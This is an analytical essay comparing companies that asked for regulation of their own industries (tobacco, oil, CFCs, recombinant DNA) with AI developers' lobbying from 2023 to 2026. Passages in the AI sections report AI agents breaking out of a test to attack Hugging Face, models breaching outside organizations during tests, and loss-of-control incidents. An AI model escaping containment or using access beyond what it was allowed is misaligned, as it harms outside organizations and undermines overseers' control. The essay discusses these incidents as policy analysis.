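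Philip Morris's reasons for supporting FDA regulation are unusually well documented because a 1998 legal settlement forced the tobacco industry to release internal papers. In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone draw on about 3,000 of them. Managers thought regulation was inevitable and expected milder terms from a Republican Congress than from a later Democratic one. They also wanted to repair the company's image, which was hurting its share price, its political influence and its employees' morale. In the company's own poll of March 2001, 50 percent of adults viewed it unfavorably, but only 35 percent did once they knew it supported FDA regulation.

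Philip Morris also used twelve focus groups to test what to say about its motives. Participants found business reasons more believable than moral ones, and the company built its message around stability, predictability and uniformity. Market research had shaped its admission of self-interest, though such admissions normally sound candid.

In public, Philip Morris called for "tough" but "reasonable" regulation. In private, its lawyers had drafted model bills, and it insisted on a condition that its published proposals left out, which was that Congress keep a 1965 provision that prevented states from requiring their own warnings and blocked some lawsuits against cigarette makers. When a senator's staff proposed to repeal the provision, the company's chief lobbyist told them it would do everything in its power to kill the bill. The condition resembles the amendment to the House bill that Harvard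 had supported, but repeal would have taken away a protection that Philip Morris already had, so even a sincere supporter of regulation might have objected.

The company also hid some of its lobbying. A senior executive told a newspaper that the company did not back a House bill, though its public relations firm had apparently prepared talking points and letters for it. One of the company's lawyers told a congressman that opposition from other tobacco companies was useful because it would keep people from seeing the effort as pro-tobacco.

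McDaniel and Malone suspected that Philip Morris had endorsed a stricter bill in 2004 knowing the bill would fail. But the company still supported FDA regulation when Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009, so it apparently did want a law.

Philip Morris's rivals thought it supported the law out of self-interest. Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* reports their complaint that the law would help the market leader solidify its position. Some people called an earlier version the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", according to NBC News' *Cigarette makers split as tobacco wars resume*. Limits on advertising make it harder for a smaller brand to win customers from a well-known one. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer quoted in Alston & Bird's *Marc Scheineson Quoted by Dow Jones* (2009), thought Philip Morris was betting that it could survive whatever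 the FDA required and that some weaker competitors could not.

Barker was less sure that the company would gain, because less advertising would probably shrink the whole market. If a company has half of a market and that market shrinks by a tenth, the company needs nearly 56 percent of the remaining sales to sell as much as before. The 1998 settlement had also left little advertising to restrict. The rivals' complaint was a forecast, and testing it would require market shares from the years since 2009.

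Philip Morris gave more public-spirited reasons for supporting the FDA measures. It said that cigarettes lacked national manufacturing standards and that counterfeits put honest sellers at a disadvantage (Convenience Store News, *Philip Morris Affirms Support of FDA Measures*). When President Obama described the law as a step in a long fight against tobacco companies, a spokesman for Altria, the parent company, replied, "It's important to remember we supported this" (The Washington Times, 2009).

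The 2009 law authorized the FDA to put graphic images of smoking's effects in its warnings. Philip Morris had privately sought text-only warnings in 2001, and in May 2020 it sued to stop the images, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *Philip Morris USA Leads Second Lawsuit Challenging FDA's Updated Graphic Warning Label* (2020). It sued again in Georgia in December 2024. The judge found that the FDA's rule was consistent with the law but threw it out because the agency had not followed the required procedure, according to Law360's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration*.

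These lawsuits are weaker evidence of bad faith than they seem, because a company that had opposed the law also sued once the FDA began enforcing it. R.J. Reynolds led a similar suit shortly before Philip Morris, which had supported the law, filed its own in 2020. Philip Morris most likely wanted FDA regulation but had never wanted graphic warnings.

### ExxonMobil and the carbon tax

ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, endorsed a carbon tax in January 2009, just before Obama took office. In May 2021 Keith McCoy, a senior lobbyist for the company, discussed that position on a video call with a reporter he took for a recruiter. The reporter worked for Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigative arm. Unearthed's *Inside Exxon's playbook* quotes McCoy as saying that a carbon tax "is not going to happen" and that supporting one gives the company a "talking point".

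Darren Woods, who had succeeded Tillerson, condemned the remarks and apologized. He said that McCoy had not helped develop the company's policy and that its commitment to carbon pricing was firm (Axios's *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace*, 2021). McCoy also apologized and said his statements did not represent the company's positions. Another executive, Erik Oswald, said the remarks had hindered the company's lobbying for the tax (Washington Examiner's *Exxon Mobil's Erik Oswald looks to prove credibility on carbon tax support*). In December 2021 ExxonMobil was still calling for a price on carbon, according to S&P Global (2021).

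McCoy's prediction does not by itself show that the company was insincere. People often support laws they expect to fail, and McCoy also said on the recording that ExxonMobil would support a bill and help write it if anyone proposed one. He also had some reason to sound worldly, since he thought he was talking to a recruiter.

If his account is right, though, the company gained from asking for the rule and not from the rule itself. Such a request is neither sincere nor strategic in the usual sense, and could be called hollow. Suppose a tax would cost a company $1 billion and endorsing it brings goodwill worth $20 million. The endorsement pays as long as it raises the chance of the tax by less than 2 percentage points. A company that is sure nobody will pass the tax can endorse it at no risk.

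Tillerson's statements are better evidence than the recording. In 2009 he presented the tax as an alternative to Obama's planned cap-and-trade system, which would have limited emissions and let companies trade permits. In 2013, after Congress had rejected cap and trade, he said he would not support introducing a carbon tax at that time, because technology and less intrusive policies could still achieve a lot. He may have changed his mind, but a company that wanted the tax mainly as an argument against another policy would probably have made the same shift. The 2013 statement also undercuts McCoy's boast that ExxonMobil had been saying the same thing for a decade.

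The company's lobbying reports show a similar pattern. Democratic staff on the House Oversight Committee counted 3,292 instances from 2011 to 2021 in which ExxonMobil or its outside lobbyists reported working on a particular bill in a particular quarter (*Analysis of the Fossil Fuel Industry's Legislative Lobbying and Capital Expenditures*, 2021). Only 18 of these, or 0.55 percent, concerned carbon pricing. The company reported lobbying 74 times against bills to repeal its tax breaks. The count does not measure how hard anyone worked, and a company has less to do on bills that are unlikely to pass. Still, 18 instances in ten years is very little for a company's main climate policy.

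By contrast, Altria spent $83 million on lobbying between 2003 and 2009, more than the rest of the tobacco industry combined, according to a hostile Washington Examiner column, *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*. Not all of that money went to the tobacco law, but the company was clearly prepared to work for it. Philip Morris's request was probably strategic, while ExxonMobil's looks closer to hollow. With no carbon tax in place, ExxonMobil never had to show whether its request was sincere.

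### The tests applied to every case

| Request | Was there already a threat of law? | Who would pay most | How specific | Private record | Afterward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation, 1926 | Earlier bills had failed | Barnstormers | Backed a named bill | Little known | Praised the regulator |
| Airlines, 1938 | Federal review under way | Newcomers and passengers | Routes, fares and entry | Little known | Fought newcomers, later divided |
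| DuPont's limit, 1986 | Yes, in the United States | CFC makers and users | No level or date | Fits its own assessment | Backed the treaty |
| DuPont's phase-out, 1988 | Treaty signed, no phase-out law | CFC makers and users | Goal without a date | Discussed public credit | Resisted faster cuts, then favored them |
| Biologists, 1974 | No | Scientists, signers included | Two classes of experiment | Quiet patent application | Mostly complied, fought a statute |
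| Chemical makers, 2016 | Yes, from the states | Chemical makers | Published principles | Little known | Sued and sought amendments |
| Philip Morris, 2009 | Yes, from the FDA | Smaller rivals, by their account | Vague in public, detailed in private | Hidden conditions | Sued over warnings |
| ExxonMobil, from 2009 | Yes, cap and trade | Energy users | General support for a tax | "Talking point" | No tax to obey |

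The biologists of 1974 have the strongest case for sincerity, because nobody was threatening them with a law and they stopped experiments they wanted to do. Every other group that asked for rules had some reason to expect government action, so the timing of their requests does little to show which were sincere.

Private records are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Philip Morris looks worst partly because a court settlement made its files public. The airlines of 1938 may have written equally embarrassing memos that no historian has found.

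Nearly every group that asked for rules later resisted some part of the regulation it had helped bring about. The part each group resisted is more informative than the resistance itself. Biologists objected to outsiders controlling the rules, which they had tried to avoid from the beginning, and Philip Morris objected to warnings it had privately opposed since 2001.

### Whether motive matters if the rule is good

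A good rule protects people just as well when a company asked for it out of self-interest. On this view, legislators should estimate how many lives a bill would save and what it would cost, without judging the lobbyists' motives. Vince Willmore of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids took roughly this position in 2009, when he conceded to Investor's Business Daily that the tobacco bill could strengthen Philip Morris but defended it anyway.

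If a selfish supporter were enough to discredit a bill, opponents could discredit nearly any bill, and companies would have less reason to support good rules.

The main reason to consider motive is that it helps predict what the asker will do next. A bill is still unfinished when a company endorses it, and the company will usually help draft it. After the bill passes, the company will comment on the regulator's proposals, decide which ones to challenge in court, and lobby over the regulator's budget. Before the tobacco law passed, Barker warned that any FDA rule Philip Morris disliked would invite a lawsuit, and the dispute over graphic warnings supported his prediction.

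Critics found signs of the industry's influence in the law's text. *Compromise or Capitulation?* points out that the law required the FDA to consider whether a standard was technically achievable and whether it would create demand for contraband. Manufacturers could dispute either point in court. The law also barred states from setting most product standards, although states had acted first on fire-safe cigarettes while the industry blocked federal action.

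Legislators could have found these clauses by reading the bill, whatever they thought of Philip Morris's motives. Foreseeing twenty years of enforcement from a bill's text is much harder, and a judgment about motive is more useful there. But knowing what a company stands to gain or lose may be enough. R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris took opposite sides on the law, but both sued over the warnings, which was predictable because both sold cigarettes. Sincerity should make a visible difference mainly when a company's interests change, because a sincere supporter would keep supporting a rule that no longer benefited it.

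### A safety rule that keeps newcomers out

Suppose an established company asks for a law that requires safety tests for new products but exempts those already on sale. An old product injures 10 in every 1,000 customers a year. New products would injure 6 in 1,000 without testing and 4 in 1,000 with it. If 100,000 people switched to the new products, they would suffer 600 injuries a year with no law, and 400 if every new product made it through testing.

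Now suppose the test is so expensive that only a quarter of those people can get a new product. That quarter suffers 100 injuries, and the 75,000 who stay with the old product suffer 750, for a total of 850. The law then causes more injuries than it prevents, even though its purpose is good and every test works. With these figures, the law helps only if more than two-thirds of the people who want to switch can do so.

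Someone who thinks motive is irrelevant can rightly reject this law on the numbers alone, but legislators seldom have such numbers when they vote. If they suspect that the company wants to keep newcomers out, they know to look closely at the exemption and the price of the test, and to expect the company to defend both later. But suspicion does not prove that the clauses are bad. There may be an honest reason to exempt old products, such as the difficulty of testing thousands of them at once.

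The 2009 tobacco law has a rule of this general kind. A new tobacco product needs FDA approval, and one way to get it is to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one on sale by February 15, 2007, according to Midpage's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2016). House members introduced an earlier version of the bill that day. The date may have been a sensible way to stop companies from rushing products onto the market, but it also favored companies with established brands.

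The barrier then held back Altria itself, which wanted to sell new vapes and nicotine pouches as smokers moved away from cigarettes. In September 2026 its subsidiaries sued to make the FDA overhaul its product reviews (Rumney and Stempel, 2026, *Altria sues FDA over tobacco product review system*). Sal Mancuso, Altria's chief executive, said that reviews meant to take about six months had sometimes taken six years, while illegal products, particularly from China, took market share. He still wanted "a high standard", but a streamlined one (Rogelberg, 2026, *Altria CEO says 'responsibility needs to be at the heart'*). In October a judge paused the case at both sides' request while the FDA works on replacement rules (Capriel, 2026, *Vape Cos. FDA Suit On Hold As Agency Reviews Policy*).

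If the FDA is missing a legal deadline by years, a sincere supporter of the 2009 law could have brought the same suit. But Altria began its campaign to overhaul the reviews when those reviews were holding back its own products, so the suit is better evidence of self-interest than of sincere support for the law.

Legislators can learn more by changing a bill before they pass it. In the example, they could offer to pay for small companies' safety tests. The tests would be just as strict and the established company's costs would not rise, but it would lose its protection from newcomers. If it then dropped its support, it had probably wanted that protection. Legislators would learn less by making it test its old products too, because a company that sincerely wanted safer products might still object to the expense.

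## What AI developers have asked for since 2023

AI regulation can place very different burdens on the companies that ask for it. A licensing law would require a developer to get permission to build or release a powerful model. Other laws would require it to test the model for dangers, disclose the results, or allow outside audits. Developers have also asked Congress to preempt state laws and, since the summer of 2026, to help control how fast AI advances. A company can support disclosure while opposing licensing, so its requests are best considered separately.

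### From licenses to disclosure

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known early request at a Senate hearing in May 2023. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licenses of developers that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits. Licensing would have been a strict rule, but Altman did not say what level of capability should require a license. The requirement would have burdened both OpenAI and anyone trying to catch up with it.

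TIME reported a month later that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 for milder rules, asking them not to treat general-purpose models such as its GPT-3 as high-risk.

By 2025 OpenAI had dropped its call for a license. In March it asked the White House for a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would exempt developers from state AI laws. In May Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, according to MIT Technology Review. Lobbying reports list the amounts and subjects, but companies do not have to disclose which side they took.

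For a time, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also asked for less. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Senate in July 2023 for a system of testing and auditing new models, but by 2025 the company was campaigning mainly for disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei explains that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take. He argues that detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers, whereas disclosure would produce evidence for a better law later. This is a reasonable explanation, though disclosure is also the easiest rule to follow for a company that already publishes safety reports.

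### Two California bills

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required much more than disclosure. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

Anthropic would not support the first version of the bill. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop a planned state agency and to sharply narrow the state's power to act before harm occurred. Legislators largely met both requests, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain.

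OpenAI opposed even the amended bill. It argued that the bill would drive engineers out of California and that the federal government should handle such risks, an objection no amendment could have met. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta builds open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, and it objected that developers would be responsible for what strangers did with those models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator made similar arguments on behalf of small companies. Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, said California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September.

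SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is mostly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every 26 minutes, so the law relies heavily on bad publicity to make developers comply.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. While the bill was pending, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom warning that some 1,000 state bills could create a "patchwork" of rules. It asked California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had accepted Europe's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. After the law passed, Meta called it a positive step, but Andreessen Horowitz still complained that regulating model development would entrench the biggest developers.

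In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs listed SB 53 among the laws the company had supported (Lehane, 2026). The 2025 letter was less supportive than this suggests.

### Money for candidates

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped start Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million for candidates who favor light regulation and a single national standard. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law similar to SB 53. Lehane also lists RAISE among the laws OpenAI supported.

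Brockman gave his own money, so his donations do not prove what OpenAI's policy was. Still, a legislator weighing the company's endorsement could hardly ignore that its president was helping to fund a campaign against the sponsor.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safety rules. This was a fifth of what Leading the Future had announced. The donation is better evidence that Anthropic wanted some regulation than a letter would be, but it does not show how strict Anthropic wanted the rules to be.

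### Audits, from the states up

In 2026 both companies moved from supporting disclosure toward supporting outside audits. They backed Illinois's SB 315, an audit law, and OpenAI supported audits in a Massachusetts bill. Lehane, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls this approach "reverse federalism," in which states agree on similar rules that Congress can then adopt for the whole country. OpenAI had set out the federal half of the plan in June in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed a national framework built on the state laws and a stronger role for CAISI, the federal government's AI testing center.

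OpenAI's requests became more specific after July, when its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it asked California to add rules to SB 53, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to Lehane, one of these would require a developer to notify another organization promptly in writing if the developer's model gets past that organization's security without permission and reaches protected systems or confidential data. The rule would apply to every developer SB 53 covers.

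On September 9 OpenAI endorsed four more California bills:

| Bill | What it would do | Who would have to comply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 813 | Set up a way to designate organizations qualified to assess AI risks | Organizations that want to be designated |
| AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register and stay independent | Auditors |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Companies offering those chatbots to young people |
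| AB 1864 | Require screening of orders for synthetic genes | Makers of genes and gene-synthesis machines |

As Lehane describes them, SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate the people who check developers, but neither requires developers to hire them. AB 1864 imposes duties on a different industry. The legislature had already passed all four bills, so OpenAI's support could influence only the governor. Newsom signed two of them that week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Lehane admits that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the bills and says the recent jump in capabilities changed its mind.

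In the same post, Lehane called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. The rules would cover testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, and bind only the "handful" of laboratories building the most capable systems. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the request to the company's concern that AI could speed up its own development. Lehane did not specify a threshold or penalty, or name a bill. The Next Web also lists a compulsory alignment check before deployment among OpenAI's requests, but Lehane's post describes it as a check OpenAI had introduced for its own model.

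At least one bill was available to endorse. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a 269-page draft that would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In exchange, it would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that labor unions and consumer groups objected to the suspension, and that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The sponsors introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act.

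### Asking for the power to slow down

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders.

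The employees asked for the ability to slow down but did not say when anyone should use it, which made the statement easy to sign. OpenAI endorsed it as a company, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Building tools to measure and verify progress would cost the companies little, but using them could cost a great deal.

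Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers had to slow down now, because AI was starting to help build its successors and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable group of agents might do. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
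2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and asked governments to require it of other companies. Amodei said that some forms of coordination in the second step were legally difficult and needed government support. But in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he urged companies to start setting standards voluntarily because legislation takes time.

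Altman agreed that AI needed pacing and promised to let evaluators in too. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Neither endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. Anthropic had filed draft papers for a public share offering, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, records the suspicion that the essay was marketing for the offering. The suspicion is hard to test, because a reputation for caution may attract some investors, but a promise to slow the company's main product should worry others.

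President Trump rejected a slowdown. On September 29, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a self-regulation agreement that is not legally binding. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In his June essay, Amodei asked for binding rules modeled on aviation safety. Outside testers would examine each powerful model for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block a release that posed an unacceptable risk, though Amodei wanted safeguards against political favoritism. He promised substantial financial backing for the proposal.

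On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress. It would require testing, safety plans, public reports and regular outside evaluation. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce. To stop a model, the department would have to convince a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. No other federal agency could stop a model.

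Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, finds Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Developers would pay evaluators directly. The draft forbade tying that pay to the results, but a developer could presumably still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. Before issuing an order, a judge would have to consider how it would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not mention the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use.

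The draft also overrode SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, and Anthropic had supported all three. In June the company had said states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

Anthropic had a good reason to fear giving the executive branch too much power, because the Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought that even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit powers a hostile president could abuse. He also preferred the rules on auditors' access to information in Anthropic's draft bill over those in FRONTIER, and noted that no other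 leading developer had proposed a bill.

Trump's hostility explains the judge much better than it explains the preemption, because state laws gave him no power over Anthropic. The company had also tried in 2024 to limit what California's government could do before any harm occurred.

Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough".

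### A speed limit

On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out what a federal law should contain. By then Democrats had won both chambers of Congress and were due to take control in January, which made a stricter law more likely, though it could still face resistance from the White House (Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The new proposals differed from the October draft on the points that critics had attacked:

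| | June 2026 | October draft bill | November essay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can stop a dangerous model | The government | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government |
| Who checks developers | A federal agency, or private bodies it authorizes and inspects | Private evaluators who register and certify themselves | Independent testers, and evaluators inside each company |
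| State laws on advanced AI | States keep authority unless there is a strong federal law | Federal law overrides the main ones | States may go further in most areas |
| Pace of development | Tests for automated AI research | Some provisions on automated AI research | A waiting period, and safety thresholds before further advances |

According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect developers from lawsuits when they fail to take reasonable care.

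The waiting period is the most specific request any developer has made about the pace of development. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a reactor. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its own new models this way, except for safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei offered the 14-day rule and a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model as first steps toward the law he wanted.

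Suppose two laboratories are 60 days apart, and each uses its newest model to speed up research on the next. If only the leader waits 60 days, its rival can catch up, but if both wait, the leader keeps its advantage. Anthropic can therefore sincerely want everyone to wait 60 days or more while accepting a wait of only 14 days for itself. But a leader that cared only about staying ahead would also like a rule that made its rivals wait.

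The burden would fall on every developer near the frontier, and Anthropic has shown it will bear some of that burden alone. Others want much more. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

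Bullock agreed with much of the essay but did not believe Anthropic would act on it. He said the only federal bill the company had promoted was the October draft, which contained few of the measures Amodei now recommended. He suggested writing the strong bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports that bill. Amodei has promised to make such a law one of his top priorities.

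### The charge of shutting out rivals

Many critics think the leading developers want rules that only they can afford. Freedom Bunker, a partisan website, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video startup Argil, as saying that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and "close the club behind them". Alberto quotes China's *Global Times* as accusing Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies" to hold back Chinese AI.

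The developers' main reply is that small companies would be exempt. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's June framework covers developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Argil would be far below both limits. The exemption is less helpful to a company trying to join the leaders. If evaluations and security cost $25 million a year, they would take up 5 percent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but 0.05 percent for one earning $50 billion.

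In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha offers another defense, that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead of Anthropic. This is largely true, since he asked for testing in 2023, long before Anthropic had a lead that a barrier to entry could protect. However, he asked for less while Anthropic was catching up, and asked for testing again once it was among the leaders.

Developers of open-weights models have more reason to worry. A company that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw it if a regulator objects, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A power to reverse releases would push regulators to be stricter with open models before release. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI signed a public letter supporting open weights, and Lehane wrote that safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". Anthropic did not sign.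 It replied that it had never advocated a ban, but called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's own work as well as public safety.

The October draft does not fit the charge very well, because rules that evaluators could satisfy cheaply, and that the government could enforce only in an emergency, would have been a poor barrier against competitors. They would have protected Anthropic mainly from regulators. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, have a similar worry about Amodei's November plan. They think nobody can yet reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be, so companies might carry on much as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

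## Where the comparison with AI developers holds and where it fails

When governments limited CFCs in 1987, they could not predict exactly how much ozone the gases would destroy, but they could count the tons each factory made. Regulators have no comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Advanced AI should be easier to regulate in one respect, because only a few companies can train the most capable models.

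| | CFCs, late 1980s | Recombinant DNA, mid-1970s | Advanced AI, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profitable substitute | Likely within about five years | Weakened bacteria for most experiments | None for the most capable models |
| Harm | Measured, and traced to chlorine | Feared but never observed | Break-ins traced to AI agents; larger harms only feared |
| Who must obey | A few large producers | A small academic field | A handful of developers, plus users of open models |
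| Common funder or government | None worldwide | NIH, through its grants | The US government, for American developers |
| Rivals abroad | Treaty with trade restrictions | Similar rules in other countries | Export controls on chips |
| Who pays most | Producers and users without substitutes | Scientists without secure laboratories | Developers near the frontier |
| What a rule can count or name | Tons produced | Classes of experiment | Computation used in training |

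### A product with no replacement

DuPont could give up CFCs with little financial loss because they made up so little of its sales, and it hoped to sell the same customers another gas. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to their best models, so a rule limiting the pace of development would delay their main product. Google and Meta have other large businesses, as DuPont did, but they have not been noticeably more supportive of limits. Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* that Sundar Pichai was not ready to pause.

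Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, suggests investing in "narrow and controllable" systems for specific problems as a substitute (Aguirre, 2024, *The Pause Letter*). He sees no reason to think that medicine or science needs vastly more powerful ones. Narrow systems might sell well, but they would have the same difficulty as the substitutes for CFCs, because customers have little reason to buy a specialized system if a general one does the same job and many others. A company selling narrow systems would need a rule that held back general ones, and that rule would hurt the leading developers.

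The weakened bacteria of 1976 are a closer match because, after some delay, they let biologists do most of the experiments they wanted. Tests, monitoring and better security would likewise let a developer go on selling its models, which may be why developers asked for testing and audits years before any of them asked for limits on the pace of development.

### The 2026 incidents and the ozone hole

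In July 2026, the month of the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. These incidents turned a predicted danger of AI into an observed one, much as the ozone hole had done for CFCs.

Investigators established the cause of the Hugging Face attack much faster than scientists established the cause of the ozone hole. Scientists reported the hole in 1985, and an international panel concluded nearly three years later that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after the attack. It found that some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

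But anyone with the right instrument can measure ozone, whereas the records of an AI agent's behavior belong to the company that runs it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups complained to Senate leaders that AI companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". Mandatory incident reports would partly make up for outsiders' lack of independent measurements, which measuring stations provided for ozone.

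The groups also told the senators that the summer's events, together with whistleblowers' accounts, made it clear that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The incidents alone cannot show that much. By 1984 Antarctica had lost about 40 percent of its spring ozone, so the hole was already a large part of the harm people feared. The break-ins, by contrast, were far smaller than the disasters AI developers warn about. According to Baker Botts, the incidents developers have disclosed involved no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion.

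An attack by an AI agent is more like bacteria escaping from a secure laboratory. The escape proves that containment failed, but not what a more dangerous organism would do. In 1974, biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments even though they knew of no such escape.

### Few developers, but no common funder

Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) called the developers that could go beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, "a very small pool of actors". The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House, would cover only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

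In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan recalls that very few people did recombinant DNA work in 1975. The tools have since become so cheap and common that he finds another Asilomar hard to imagine.

The same could happen with AI. If the computation needed for a given level of capability fell by half every year, then in about three years and four months a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today with a tenth of the computation. The rule would no longer apply to that developer. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would bring in more developers. The rule also wouldn't cover people who alter an open-weights model that someone else has trained.

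AI also has no equivalent of NIH, which could make rules without Congress because it paid for nearly all recombinant DNA research. Private investors and customers pay for AI. Paul Berg, who led the 1974 pause, warned that scientists at public institutions must act early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late" (quoted in Blue and Hogan, 2024, *Getting democracy wrong*). He also told Grace that people lost interest in banning recombinant DNA research once they saw that it could lead to commercial products.

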